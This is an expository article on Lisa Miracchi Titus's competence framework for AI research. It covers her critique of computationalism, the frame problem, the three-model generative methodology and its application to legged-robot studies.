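# Lisa Miracchi Titus's competence framework for artificial intelligence research

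## What Titus proposed and what question it answers

The competence framework for artificial intelligence research is a method for scientists and engineers who want to build an artificial agent with a mind. The philosopher Lisa Miracchi Titus, then publishing as Lisa Miracchi, proposed it in 2019 in *A competence framework for artificial intelligence research* (*Philosophical Psychology*, volume 32, issue 5, pages 588 to 633). She asks how researchers should study the relation between intelligent behavior and the machinery that produces it. She argues that they should describe the behavior in its own terms, as the exercise of an agent's abilities, and then find out by experiment how computation, body and environment give rise to it.

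Titus came to the subject from philosophy of mind. In the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Growing Up in Academia with Lisa Miracchi* (2023), Titus recalls wanting to question computational theories of the mind as a doctoral student at Rutgers University, where many people regarded them as the only viable framework for cognitive science. After the doctorate in 2014 and a fellowship at New York University, Titus joined the University of Pennsylvania and soon became involved with its robotics laboratory, GRASP (General Robotics, Automation, Sensing and Perception). Titus found roboticists fairly open to unfamiliar theoretical ideas because "the robot has to work." Penn Today (2016), the university's news service, described a collaboration with the roboticist Daniel Koditschek to apply ideas about intelligence to building robots. Koditschek commented on parts of the 2019 article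 and suggested one of its terms. *Examples of Gibsonian Affordances in Legged Robotics Research Using an Empirical, Generative Framework* (Roberts, Koditschek and Miracchi, 2020) then applied the method to six projects on walking and running robots. Titus later taught at the University of Denver and, according to ConnectSafely's *Lisa Titus*, joined Meta in 2024 as an AI policy manager.

The notion of competence came from Titus's earlier work in the theory of knowledge, where philosophers use it to explain how knowing something differs from being right by luck. In papers from 2015 and 2017, Titus contrasted achievements with "degenerate" exercises of a competence, in which the person's internal processing is the same as in a success but something about the body or surroundings differs. Someone who looks at a wax apple in good light may process the image just as they would that of a real apple,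 and still fail to see an apple. On this view, which Titus's work on AI shares, what happens inside a person's head does not by itself determine whether they have succeeded in perceiving or knowing.

### Tools and minds

AI research over the preceding decades had largely aimed at tools and applications. Titus's article concerns a different project, which it calls artificial minded intelligence (AMI). The goal is to build an agent that has a mind in the same sense as humans and animals do. A route planner is a good tool if its routes are short, whether or not it wants to get anywhere, but for AMI research the central question would be whether it has such a desire.

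Titus used the example of making coffee to explain to Penn Today what having a mind involves. A person measuring out the grounds and adding water has experiences while doing so, which is consciousness. The activity is also directed at something, the coffee, and philosophers call this directedness intentionality. Titus said that all intelligent creatures have goals and that the robots of 2016 had none. Engineers mostly worked on programming robots to represent goals, which is not the same as giving them goals. For example, a delivery robot may store the coordinates of an address and use them to steer, but a further argument is needed to show that reaching the address is the robot's own aim.

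AMI also differs from artificial general intelligence and human-level AI, two better-known targets that are usually defined by performance on some range of tasks. In *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, Miracchi (2020) argues that AMI deserves a special place even for researchers who care mainly about performance. (The frame problem, in the paper's broad sense, is the problem of designing a machine that uses information well enough to act competently.) The argument starts from how people choose the tasks. Go and chess count as tests of high intelligence because they demand it of human players, who have minds, and it is unclear whether they would still count for a player that used no effort, insight or strategy. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, some critics responded that it was not really intelligent and that it played more mechanically than a person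 does.

One could attribute such reactions to human vanity. Titus replies that researchers cannot consistently trust their intuitions when they choose Go as a mark of intelligence but distrust them when they judge how a machine plays it. This is a fair point, but it does not establish that AlphaGo's critics were right. Researchers could also be consistent by dropping both intuitions and choosing tasks for their usefulness. The research would then become tool-building again, and nobody could infer from high scores whether the system has a mind.

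This is why Titus thinks the project needs its own method. Someone building a tool can define success by a score, but someone building a mind needs a description of the mind that does more than repeat the program's specification. Otherwise they can't check whether the program produces one. Titus sets three desiderata for a framework for AMI research in the article, and in a 2018 talk on the same work at Washington University in St. Louis' *Philosophy Colloquium*, Titus said that existing AI research does not adequately satisfy them. In the notes to the article, Titus adds that a method should be flexible enough to allow that mental states may form distinctive kinds, with patterns of cause and effect that no purely computational vocabulary captures.

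### Computationalism, form and meaning

Titus wants researchers to stop taking computationalism for granted. Computationalism holds that mental states and processes are identical to computational states and processes, so remembering a birthday or looking for one's keys is itself a computation of a certain kind. Titus most often cites the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the vision scientist David Marr as representatives of this view. Computationalism is a stronger claim than that brains process information or that computation helps to produce thought. Many people who reject computationalism accept one of those weaker claims, and Titus also accepts a large role for computation.

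A computation, in the sense at issue, is a process that can be specified entirely by its formal properties. A formal property is a physical property of a system, or an abstraction from its physical properties, that can be stated without mentioning what it represents, such as the order of the characters in a message or a pattern of high and low voltages. A semantic property is one that a state has because of what it means or is about.

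Titus's frame problem paper uses an everyday case to show how formal and semantic properties can vary independently. A colleague may invite you to dinner in conversation, by email or by post. The sound waves, pixels and ink have very little in common formally, yet each message has the semantic property of being an invitation to you. The same words can also have different semantic properties. If the colleague is a close friend, they may be a draft of an invitation to somebody else, sent to ask your advice. Whether the words are an invitation or a draft depends on how they relate to the sender, to you and to the occasion, which is why Titus calls semantic properties relational.

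Computationalists know that form and meaning differ, and their strategy depends on this difference. They aim to arrange a system's formal properties to mirror its semantic ones, so that the system behaves as if meaning caused its behavior, although only form does. Titus grants that this is a powerful idea. It lets engineers design a machine's inner workings without accounting for the whole world around it, since they need to treat the world only as input and output.

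Titus calls it the "definitional methodology" when researchers define a mental process as a certain computation at the start and so never investigate how the two are related. Using artificial neural networks does not by itself avoid this. No single unit in such a network need stand for a belief or a memory, but researchers typically identify the mental state with a pattern of activity spread over many units. Titus points out in a note that this still identifies the thing to be explained with a computational state, and does so "without further comment".

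Marr's levels of description are the most influential attempt to separate different questions about such systems. The University of Basel's *Towards a Computational Model of Reality* presents each level as a question. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level concerns the steps by which it solves the problem, and the implementational level concerns where and how those steps are physically carried out. At the computational level, for example, a cash register adds, and addition is appropriate because the total should not depend on the order in which goods are rung up. At the algorithmic level, it might add column by column and carry the tens, or work in binary. At the implementational level, it consists of gears or transistors.

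Titus adds a level that this scheme lacks, the level of the agent. For example, "the bird is watching for predators" describes what the whole animal is doing, in its surroundings, for a purpose. A description at Marr's computational level would instead specify a function that the bird's visual system computes. The two are easy to confuse because both seem to describe what the system does, but treating them as the same assumes that watching is a computation.

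Marr did consider the environment. *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* points out that his computational level includes a "why" as well as a "what", and the "why" has to show that the computation suits the task. Titus's objection is narrower and harder to answer. Even the most abstract of Marr's levels describes a computation, and none of the three describes behavior while leaving open whether that behavior is a computation. Titus observes that adding an agent level puts perception and memory on the same footing as foraging, flight or writing at a desk. Researchers can then ask how much the body and the environment contribute to each.

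### The proposal

The article makes its proposal in two steps. The first is a general method, the generative methodology, which divides explanation among three coordinated models: one of the agent's intelligent behavior, one of its computational, mechanical and environmental basis, and one of how changes in the basis affect the behavior. ("Generative" here is unrelated to generative AI.) This method leaves open how to describe the agent. The second step is the competence framework, which describes the agent through its competences, roughly its abilities to succeed reliably at what it aims to do. Titus expects such descriptions to clarify qualities that roboticists already value but find hard to define, such as robustness, flexibility and autonomy. Robots suit the method because researchers can build simple ones, alter them precisely and observe what changes.

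Titus uses "competence" to mean an ability to succeed at something in the world, so it belongs to the agent acting in an environment, and one cannot specify it without referring to performance. This differs from Noam Chomsky's use of the word in linguistics, where competence is a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language and performance is the actual use of that knowledge, including slips and memory lapses.

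### A rule for research and a thesis about the mind

Titus's work involves two closely related claims. The methodological claim is that researchers should not assume at the outset that mental processes are computations. The metaphysical claim is that mental processes are not computations. A person can accept the first claim and reject the second, treating computationalism as a hypothesis that may well be true but needs to be supported.

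The notes to the 2019 article mostly defend the methodological claim. One considers a computationalist who also believes that the mind extends beyond the skull into tools and surroundings, and who might argue that watching for predators is a computation that takes in part of the environment. Titus does not try to refute this view, but asks its supporters to defend it, since it should not "fall out of our uninterrogated methodological commitments". Another note concerns an influential account of episodic memory, the memory of particular events in one's own past, proposed by the neuroscientists Demis Hassabis and Eleanor Maguire. Titus's argument requires only that rival hypotheses are worth investigating, not that this account is wrong, and that researchers whose method already identifies memory with a particular kind of computation cannot compare that hypothesis with its rivals.

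There is a good case for the methodological claim even if computationalism is true, because a scientist who suspects that two things are one still needs separate ways of describing them to find out. A computationalist could answer that every research program starts from assumptions and should be judged by whether they prove productive. This is partly right, since nobody can question everything at once. But an assumption can be judged this way only if one can tell when it has failed, and a definition of memory as a certain computation cannot fail, because anything that runs the computation then remembers by definition.

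In the 2019 notes, Titus already rejects the philosopher Michael Rescorla's argument that the contents of some computational states can be causes in their own right, and doubts that processes involving meaning should count as computations at all. The 2020 paper develops these leanings into an argument. Titus begins by asking readers to "take seriously the possibility" that intelligent agents use information in an inherently different way from computers. By the middle of the paper, Titus concludes that a truly semantic process "cannot be instantiated" by formal ones, and that the attempt to substitute form for meaning explains why the AI systems of the time were brittle and specialized. The first conclusion is the metaphysical claim, and it needs premises about meaning and causation that the methodological claim does not.

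How much the metaphysical claim rules out depends on the definition of computation. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke has defended a richer notion in which content is part of the computation itself, so a mental process might be computational without being merely formal. Titus keeps to the formal notion because AI engineers work with it. They can turn a formal specification into an algorithm and the algorithm into a running machine, but they have no comparable method for computations that already involve meaning. Titus accepts that readers who prefer Peacocke's vocabulary may see the framework as a way of carrying out his project of showing how formal computation in the right setting gives rise to computation with content.

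Neither claim implies that machines cannot think. Titus is optimistic about building artificial agents that do what intelligent agents do, and expects computation to be a large part of how they do it. Titus denies that a mind is a computer program, but a program might still help to produce one in the right body and surroundings.

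## Why Titus does not identify intelligence with computation

Titus argues that researchers should not equate intelligence with computation, because intelligent agents respond to what things mean and computations do not. Titus gives the fullest version of this argument in the 2020 paper on the frame problem, and also uses it there to explain why engineers have struggled to build machines that pick out what is relevant.

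### The frame problem

The frame problem began as a technical difficulty in logic-based AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules, one for painting an object and one for moving it. Suppose a robot paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The rules imply that the object is now in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because they don't specify whether moving an object changes its color. A programmer can add rules stating that moving an object doesn't change its color and that painting it doesn't change its position. But a system with *M* actions and *N* properties then needs almost *M* × *N* such rules. Titus calls this the Narrow Frame Problem, and according to the encyclopedia, logicians have more or less solved it.

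The wider problem of determining relevance remained. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard changes many facts, and which of them matter depends on the task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, whereas if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf where the cup stood is now clear. A programmer could write rules for what is relevant in each context, but the robot would then have to recognize the context, which would again require picking out the relevant features. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this threatened an infinite regress.

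Titus calls the broad problem of using information competently the Generalized Frame Problem. In Titus's view, researchers have usually replaced it with a more specific question, the Computationalist Frame Problem, which asks how to make a system's formal properties mirror its semantic properties. Titus takes the persistent difficulty of this problem as a sign that minds do not work that way, in which case the question may have no general answer.

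That difficulty is weak evidence by itself. The classical version of the problem arises for machines that store facts as sentences and reason over them, so their failures may reflect poor design rather than a limit on computation in general. Titus's case therefore depends mainly on the argument about meaning.

### The argument from meaning

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Intelligent agents respond to what things mean. Their perceptions, beliefs and desires affect what they do because of what those states are about.
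- Meaning is relational. A belief about the novelist Toni Morrison relates the believer to Morrison, so a description of the believer's brain alone leaves something out.
- Computation is formal. One can specify a computation completely without mentioning the body or the world.
- Therefore, a process in which an agent responds to meaning is not a computation.

Someone who accepts the last two premises could still reject the first. In *Cognitive Computation sans Representation*, Schweizer also holds that content is extrinsic to computation, but keeps the computational theory of mind and denies that representation is what makes a system mental. Titus therefore needs independent reasons to think that meaning affects behavior.

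One reason is that some tasks requiring intelligence are hard to describe without mentioning people's actions and motives. Titus's example is working out that a former spouse is manipulating your children to control you, which involves reasoning about what the person did and why they might have done it. Titus also argues that attempts to replace mental explanations with neural or computational ones have had very limited success. Researchers often slip from showing that intervening on the brain changes a mental process to claiming that they have found a brain mechanism that performs the mental function. These are good reasons to keep mental descriptions for now, though later science could still replace them.

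### The dinner invitation

Titus's main example is the rule of etiquette that you do not show up empty-handed when a colleague invites you to dinner. Gifts, like invitations, have no common physical form. Wine, flowers, dessert or a toy for the colleague's child would all satisfy the rule, but a bottle of wine that you had bought for yourself on the way and meant to take home would not.

The rule also supports counterfactuals, meaning that we can use it to work out what would happen if things were different. Titus argues that there may be no narrower rule that does the same. You may be just as likely to bring wine as flowers, and your choice may not depend on whether the invitation came by email or in conversation. In that case, we cannot replace the rule with a list linking particular sights and sounds to particular movements.

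Peacocke tried to align algorithms with rules about meaning by appealing to normal conditions. Titus replies that invitations and gifts vary just as much under normal conditions. On Titus's account, many algorithms are at work, and triggering the right one in the right situation takes a great deal of coordination. Calling the rule itself a computation hides this coordination.

A computationalist could give Titus a reply that does not appear in the published exchange. A program can have an internal state that any kind of invitation switches on, and a planning routine that uses that state to select a gift, instead of linking each input directly to a movement. Language models already recognize invitations in wordings that nobody listed in advance, and engineers can formally specify everything such a model does between input and output. A program can also include coordination, as when an operating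 system schedules processes.

Titus could reply that the wording alone does not determine whether a message is an invitation, since a friend might send the same words as a draft. But a person who received that draft with no other clue would also mistake it for an invitation. People, too, respond to distant facts only through their senses and memories. So the example does not show whether the processing inside a person's head is computational.

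The dinner example does support a claim about kinds. A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, so we cannot define sunburn by the state of the skin alone, even though every particular sunburn is a patch of damaged skin. Similarly, recognizing an invitation might not be a kind of computation even if each particular case of it consists of a computation in the right surroundings. The example does not establish Titus's stronger statement that formal processes cannot instantiate a semantic one.

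### Content as a cause

The premise that agents respond to meaning fits badly with the usual view of computation. Rescorla's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a person who walks to the sink rather than the refrigerator because they want water rather than orange juice. The content of the desire seems to explain where the person goes. But if computation responds only to formal properties, content may be like the shadow of a moving car, whose positions follow a regular pattern although none of them affects the next.

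Titus avoids this result by denying that mental processes are computations. Rescorla's *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation* instead rejects the usual picture of computation. Rescorla uses an interventionist theory of causation, on which one factor is causally relevant to another if changing the first is a way of changing the second. Rescorla applies this theory to machines and people in *Bayesian Models*, an interview with 3:16. Users give an ordinary computer's states their meaning. If they decided that the figures in a spreadsheet stood for euros instead of dollars, the machine would run exactly as before, so the meaning is causally irrelevant. A person's thoughts have their meaning partly because of how they function in that person's mind and connect with the world. Changing your desire for water into a desire for orange juice would also require changing the underlying representation,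 and you would then behave differently.

Titus thinks this argument fails, but mainly replies, in the notes to the 2019 article, that it would not help computationalists even if it succeeded. As Titus reads Rescorla, a formal description is enough to capture everything a mental state causes, even when a description in terms of meaning is also available. Mental states would then have no distinctive pattern of causes and effects.

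This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that every mental state has a complete formal description. It is less effective against Rescorla's position in the interview, where he, like Peacocke, also rejects the premise that computation must operate on formal items. He points out that the definition of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, does not specify what its symbols are. He also thinks that what a mental representation represents is often part of what makes it that representation. His dispute with Titus is therefore partly about which processes to call computations.

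### Formal computation and its surroundings

In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan accepts that computation is formal and denies that everyday meaning belongs in the computational theory. One of her examples is a filter from Marr's theory of vision that helps detect sharp changes in light across the retina by computing a mathematical function. The filter would compute the same function in an auditory system, or on a planet where light behaved differently. Egan also imagines a visual mechanism that tracks edges on Earth and an exact copy that tracks shadows elsewhere. The same computational theory covers both. Words such as "edge" and "shadow" belong to an "intentional gloss", which theorists add to make clear how the mathematics helps a creature see.

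Titus agrees with Egan that researchers assign everyday contents informally, and that only mathematical contents are part of their rigorous theories. But Titus is more optimistic that empirical research can explain how states come to have everyday content.

Titus's and Egan's positions are closer than this suggests. Egan's theory explains a creature's success at seeing by combining the computation with general facts about the environment, such as the fact that certain sharp changes in light usually mark the boundaries of objects. Egan had already argued in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999) that psychologists can use relational terms for what they want to explain and formal terms for the states that explain it. Titus's argument does not count against this kind of computational explanation, because Egan does not need to say that seeing is identical to a computation.

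Other philosophers doubt that form alone determines which computation a system performs. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, uses the example of an electronic gate with two inputs, whose output voltage is high if at least one input is high:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | high |
| high | low | high |
| low | high | high |
| low | low | low |

If "high" stands for true, the gate computes OR, because the output is true when either input is. If "low" stands for true, the same gate computes AND, because the output is true only when both inputs are. Shagrir describes two ways of connecting the gate to touch sensors and a movable arm, one in which OR explains the arm's movements and one in which AND does. Since the gate is the same in both, Shagrir concludes that something outside it determines which function it computes, and proposes that the deciding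 factor is what the voltages represent.

Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the deciding facts concern how the gate responds to different voltages, and that these facts are causal, not semantic. If she is right, computation still doesn't depend on meaning, as Titus's argument requires. But Egan grants that some of the deciding facts are external to the gate, so a computation might depend on what the system is connected to. This is a problem for Titus's further assumption that one can specify a computation without mentioning the system's surroundings.

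Harbecke and Shagrir (2026) use the same phenomenon in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content* to argue that content can affect behavior even if computation is insensitive to it. If they are right, a computationalist could accept Titus's claim that meaning makes a difference without defining computation in terms of meaning.

Titus asks supporters of the extended mind to defend the claim that watching for predators is a computation. They also face a problem that Titus does not mention. If the computation includes part of the field as well as the bird, a designer can no longer treat the world as only input and output, and computationalism loses one of its main practical attractions.

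Critics of embodied cognition ask why the body and environment should count as part of a mental process when they might merely cause it. Miracchi (2019), in *Embodied Cognition and the Causal Roles of the Mental*, replies that these critics typically assume that cognition is identical to information processing. If mental states are instead higher-level states whose causes and effects differ from those of any of their constituents, then both the body and information processing can be constituents.

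### Thermoregulation

Titus uses thermoregulation to show what such a higher-level state or capacity could be like. An animal keeps its temperature within a suitable range through several mechanisms, such as sweating and shivering. If one mechanism fails, others tend to compensate and the animal usually survives, but it may die if thermoregulation itself fails. Natural selection can therefore favor thermoregulation itself, and often does so by adding mechanisms or coordinating them better. Titus concludes that one cannot identify the capacity with its mechanisms, although it depends on them completely.

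A functionalist, who defines mental states by what they do rather than by what they are made of, can accept all of this and still be a computationalist. Consider a storage system that keeps copies of each file on several disks. Any one disk can fail without loss of data, so the system's ability to preserve files is not identical to the working of any disk. But the ability is still computational, because an engineer can specify formally how the system copies and recovers files. The thermoregulation example therefore does not settle whether a capacity is a computation at some higher level. If surviving the failure of parts were enough to make a capacity non-computational, the storage system's ability would be non-computational too. This objection is not from the published debate.

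David Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, offers a better test. He holds that a physical system performs a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. He asks which properties a system would keep if its materials or location changed but the pattern of causes among its parts stayed the same. It might not keep flying, since an airplane on the ground can have the same internal pattern as one in the air, or digestion, which requires particular chemicals. Chalmers argues that most mental properties would survive such changes, and that a person would keep them if silicon chips gradually took over the work of the neurons.

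Thermoregulation fails this test, since a simulation can reproduce its causal pattern without warming anything. It is therefore more than computation, but the reason is that it involves heat. The example does not show whether thinking is also more than computation. In *The causal topography of cognition*, Harnad (2012) disagrees with Chalmers about minds and argues that computation can simulate the causal structure of cognition but not implement it.

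In the 2019 notes, Titus calls Chalmers's account too permissive because it implies that every system computes something. Chalmers accepts the implication but denies that it makes the account empty. A computation with 1,000 components, each with 10 possible values, has 10<sup>1000</sup> possible states. A system performs that computation only if it would move reliably from each state to the correct next one, and very few systems would.

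Titus's stronger reply uses an exception that Chalmers makes for mental states that depend partly on the environment, such as knowledge. You cannot know that it is raining if it is dry, whatever is happening in your brain. Perceiving an object and watching for predators also depend on the environment, so Titus and Chalmers agree that computation alone does not guarantee them. Chalmers thinks causal structure still captures everything the brain contributes. Titus suspects that the brain's contribution may be inseparable from those of the body and environment. Thermoregulation makes this possibility easier to imagine, but it does not show that minds are like this.

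### Episodic memory and the updated problem

Titus's methodological argument does not depend on these premises and is easiest to follow in the case of episodic memory. In the 2019 notes, Titus considers both Hassabis and Maguire's account and a 2017 paper by Hassabis and colleagues on how AI might help neuroscience. Titus points out that the 2017 paper's examples concern algorithms and their implementation, and do not test broader hypotheses about how computations relate to mental capacities.

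Suppose a team defines episodic memory as storing records of events and retrieving them when something similar happens. The team can compare ways of storing and retrieving records, but it cannot ask whether a robot that does all this remembers anything. Another team might propose that remembering also requires the robot to have experienced the events, or to use the records for its own purposes. The first team's definition rules out these hypotheses before anyone has tested them.

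A computationalist can avoid this problem by treating the identity as a discovery. Chemists could recognize water before they discovered that it is H<sub>2</sub>O. Likewise, a psychologist could identify cases of remembering without reference to computation, and then argue from the evidence that remembering is a certain computation. This reply is not in Titus's notes either. A computationalist who gives it keeps computationalism as a hypothesis but accepts Titus's point about method.

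Titus therefore restates the frame problem as the Updated Frame Problem, which is how to organize a system's computation, body and environment so that the whole system can use what is relevant when it plans and acts. Titus thinks researchers may at most be able to explain how a particular agent manages a certain range of behavior in familiar settings. A computationalist could also work on this question, but would expect computation to account for most of the answer.

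## How three linked models are meant to explain intelligent behavior

To work on the Updated Frame Problem, Titus uses the three models of the generative methodology. Miracchi defined them in the abstract for the 2018 St. Louis talk:

- The agent model describes the intelligent behavior to be explained, without reducing it to anything else. It should be precise enough for researchers to form hypotheses and measure the behavior in many contexts.
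- The basis model describes the system that produces the behavior, including its computation and mechanics. In later papers it also includes the relevant features of the environment.
- The generative model describes how changes in the basis make a difference to the behavior.

Researchers first describe the behavior, then the system, and then find out which changes in the system affect the behavior. The description of the behavior, called the agent model, may use mental terms such as "understands" or "is trying to." If researchers do not claim that their system has a mind, Titus calls this first model an emergent model, a term Koditschek suggested.

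### A steam engine with two controllers

In *Examples of Gibsonian Affordances in Legged Robotics Research*, Roberts, Koditschek and Miracchi (2020) illustrate the three models with a steam engine that must run at a set speed. In one version, an electronic sensor measures the speed and a motor opens or closes the steam valve. In the other, a Watt governor regulates the speed mechanically. Its weighted arms spin with the engine and swing outward as the engine speeds up, which partly closes the valve.

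Both versions have the same emergent model, in which the engine settles at the set speed, but different basis models. One includes the sensor and its signal processing, and the other includes the equations of motion of the spinning arms.

The generative model is a mathematical analysis of why the speed settles. A simplified analysis of the electronic version shows what this involves. Let *e* be the amount by which the engine exceeds the set speed, *m* its inertia and *b* its friction, and suppose the normal steam supply just balances the load. The controller reduces the driving force in proportion to the error and to how fast the error is growing, with settings *k*<sub>p</sub> and *k*<sub>d</sub>:

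*m* · *de/dt* = −*b e* − *k*<sub>p</sub> *e* − *k*<sub>d</sub> · *de/dt*

The error shrinks exponentially at the rate (*b* + *k*<sub>p</sub>) / (*m* + *k*<sub>d</sub>). Raising *k*<sub>p</sub> therefore brings the engine to the set speed sooner, and raising *k*<sub>d</sub> makes it approach more gradually. A fuller analysis would also have to assume that the sensor is accurate to within a certain percentage. The Watt governor needs its own analysis because its arms have inertia, and a badly designed governor can make the engine speed up and slow down repeatedly.

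In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the Watt governor to argue that a system can control something without computing. If engineers had defined speed regulation as the calculation an electronic controller performs, then by definition the governor would not regulate speed. The three models don't settle whether van Gelder was right, but engineers can use them to compare the two devices without deciding that first.

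### What it means for one thing to generate another

By Miracchi's definition in the frame problem paper, *A* generates *B* if and only if *B* obtains in virtue of *A*. Generation relates a lower level to a higher one. For example, a gas has its pressure in virtue of the motion of its molecules. The motion and the pressure occur at the same time, whereas an ordinary cause comes before its effect.

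Titus nevertheless thinks that researchers can study generation much as they study causation. Scientists can discover that smoking causes cancer without settling what causation is. An early version of this argument appears in *In Virtue of Explanations in Cognitive Science* (Miracchi 2015), the abstract of a talk at Rutgers. There Titus argues that cognitive science discovers what mental phenomena obtain in virtue of, and leaves the nature of that relation to philosophers. Titus rejects both the view that cognitive science finds only correlations between mental and non-mental phenomena and the view that it finds identities between them.

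The notes to the 2019 article cite Judea Pearl and Joseph Halpern's formal theory of causation, in which researchers write each variable as a function of others and work out what would happen if they set one variable to a new value. When this theory is applied to generation, a feature of the basis makes a difference to a behavior in a given setting if changing that feature alone would change the behavior.

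This test can miss a mechanism's contribution because the mechanisms of thermoregulation compensate for one another. An experimenter who stops an animal from shivering may see no change in its temperature and wrongly conclude that shivering plays no part. Experimenters often have to disable several mechanisms together to find out what each one contributes.

Generation also runs in only one direction, and some experiments seem to conflict with this. Neuroscientists can ask a volunteer to remember a route and observe what changes in the brain, which looks like changing the higher level to affect the lower one. The philosopher Carl Craver treats such experiments as evidence about which parts of the brain belong to a mechanism. Titus interprets them differently, to keep generation one-directional. On one such interpretation, the spoken request affects the volunteer's brain through the ears, and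 the volunteer remembers the route partly in virtue of the resulting activity.

Some consciousness researchers have made a similar proposal. Neuroscientists usually look for the neural correlates of an experience, the smallest set of brain mechanisms sufficient for it. In *Explanation in the science of consciousness*, Klein, Hohwy and Bayne (2020) point out that the usual experiments cannot establish sufficiency. For example, an experimenter may compare people seeing a face with people seeing a house and find a difference in activity in the fusiform face area. This shows only that activity there makes a difference in an awake person whose brain is otherwise intact, since nobody expects a piece of that region in a petri dish to see faces. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend looking for difference-makers instead.

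This is sensible advice for explaining existing minds, but someone building a mind needs more. A list of difference-makers may leave out everything the experimenters held constant, and a builder has to supply all of it. The steam engine analysis is stronger in this respect because it gives conditions that are enough to make the engine settle.

### Simulation and duplication

A builder also has to know whether a system has duplicated a mental process or only simulated it. A simulation reproduces all or part of a process's structure, whereas a duplicate is another instance of the process. A simulated fire doesn't burn anything, but a program that simulates a pocket calculator does calculate, because calculating is a computation. If remembering is also a computation, then a program that performs that computation is remembering.

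In the 2019 notes, Titus argues that a system can duplicate a computation and still only simulate a mental process. The system might have the right abstract structure but lack the relations to the world that give mental states their content. Suppose a program runs the same computation as the visual system of a bird watching for predators, but receives recorded input in a laboratory. The program is not watching for predators, because it has no contact with the bird's environment.

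The program matches part of the bird's basis model, but the bird's agent model is not true of the program. Researchers need to check the agent model separately, which they can do only if it describes something they can measure.

### Six studies of legged robots

Each of the six robot studies that Roberts and colleagues analyzed concerns an affordance. The psychologist James Gibson used this term for a feature of the environment that an agent can perceive and that gives it an opportunity for action. Researchers disagree about whether an agent needs complex internal models of its surroundings to use affordances. With the three models, researchers can describe how a robot uses an affordance without assuming that it represents the affordance internally.

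| Behavior (emergent model) | Robot and surroundings (basis model) | How the basis produces the behavior (generative model) |
|---|---|---|
| Running on sand with less energy | Motor-driven legs on loose, dry grains | Damping in the leg reduces the energy lost to the sand |
| Standing efficiently on uneven ground | Loads on the joints of a six-legged robot | Feedback from motor currents shifts the body toward poses that need less effort |
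| Keeping a steady heading across regular obstacles | Gait, body shape and obstacle spacing | Repeated contact turns the body until it settles at one angle |
| Climbing a wooded hill without hitting trees | Sensors for slope and nearby obstacles | A steering rule combines the uphill direction with avoidance |
| Reaching a chosen place among complicated obstacles | Known position and trained obstacle recognition | The robot steers through a simplified version of the space |
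| Rearranging several objects | A planner added to a similar navigation system | The planner orders the subtasks, and the navigation system handles obstacles |

In the third study, the robot measures only the positions and speeds of its legs. Its contact with the obstacles stabilizes its heading, even though it has no sensor for heading.

The study of running on sand shows in most detail how the models fit together. A workshop paper by Roberts, Miracchi and Koditschek (2019), *Systematizing Gibsonian affordances in robotics*, describes the robot, a four-legged machine called Minitaur whose motors can imitate springs. A typical hopping controller keeps the imitation spring soft while the robot lands, then stiffens it halfway through the step to push the body up. This works on firm ground, but on sand the sudden push drives the foot down before the body starts to rise, because the foot is much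 lighter than the body.

Sand resists the robot's foot with a force that has two parts, one roughly proportional to depth and the other roughly proportional to the square of the foot's speed. Doubling the speed quadruples the second part and the energy it takes up over the same depth. The robot cannot recover this energy because sand does not spring back.

Roberts and Koditschek solved this by adding damping that weakens the leg's push in proportion to how fast the foot is sinking. The foot then sinks more slowly, and more of the motors' energy goes into lifting the body. The robot needs to measure its foot's speed and distance from the ground, but it doesn't need an internal model of the sand. They tested the controller in simulation and on a physical apparatus that imitated such ground.

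This also shows why the environment belongs in the basis model. On a hard floor the foot does not sink, so the same damping rule would have almost nothing to respond to. Nobody could tell from the program alone that the rule saves energy.

The sixth study combines three approaches to AI that people often treat as rivals. A symbolic planner first divides the job of moving several objects into an ordered list of subtasks. As the robot carries them out, a recognition system identifies complicated obstacles from a catalog that engineers trained it on. In the related fifth study, the robot mathematically transforms each recognized obstacle into a simple round shape, plans its movement in the simplified space, and converts the result into commands for the real space. A reactive controller, which responds to current conditions with little or no memory, steers the robot around obstacles that the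 planner did not anticipate.

This robot has four legs, but the mathematics describes it as a unicycle that can roll forward and turn. A lower set of controllers coordinates the legs so that the body moves approximately like a unicycle. The unicycle model is therefore the emergent model for the legs and part of the basis model for navigation. Such arrangements, called "stacks" in the 2019 workshop paper, let researchers explain a complex behavior one level at a time.

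The formal guarantees cover how the planner and the reactive controller work together. They assume that the robot's learned recognition system identifies obstacles correctly, which has not been proved.

Roberts and colleagues recommend that robots use representations only for tasks that need them, such as mapping ground firmness for scientists who study erosion. Miracchi adds that the last two robots represent affordances at the most abstract level, but depend on lower levels that use affordances without representing them.

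The six studies are limited evidence for the method. They all come from one research group, and Koditschek is an author of each. Roberts and colleagues chose the group partly because it usually supplies formal analyses, which make the method easier to apply. Roberts and colleagues were redescribing existing work, so the studies do not show that the method leads to better robots. None of the studies claims to have produced an agent with a mind.

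These cases are also easy because hardly anyone thinks that running efficiently on sand is a computation, so a computationalist can accept all six explanations. Memory or reasoning would be a harder test, because the two sides disagree about whether the behavior is distinct from the computation in those cases.

### Trained neural networks

A trained neural network poses a different difficulty. Engineers know every equation in a large language model, but they did not individually choose its billions of numerical weights, and nobody can use those weights to prove how the model will behave in conversation. Researchers instead change its internal states and observe what happens.

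One reason to examine a system's internal structure is that a test score may not show what the system understands. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls. One looks up measurements in a table and gets 83% of a test right. The other computes *d* = ½*gt*<sup>2</sup>, which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. The first program scores higher but can't make a prediction for a time that isn't in its table. Chen and colleagues also discuss a common concern about judging systems by their internal structure, which is that the structure would not amount to understanding if it had no effect on what the system does.

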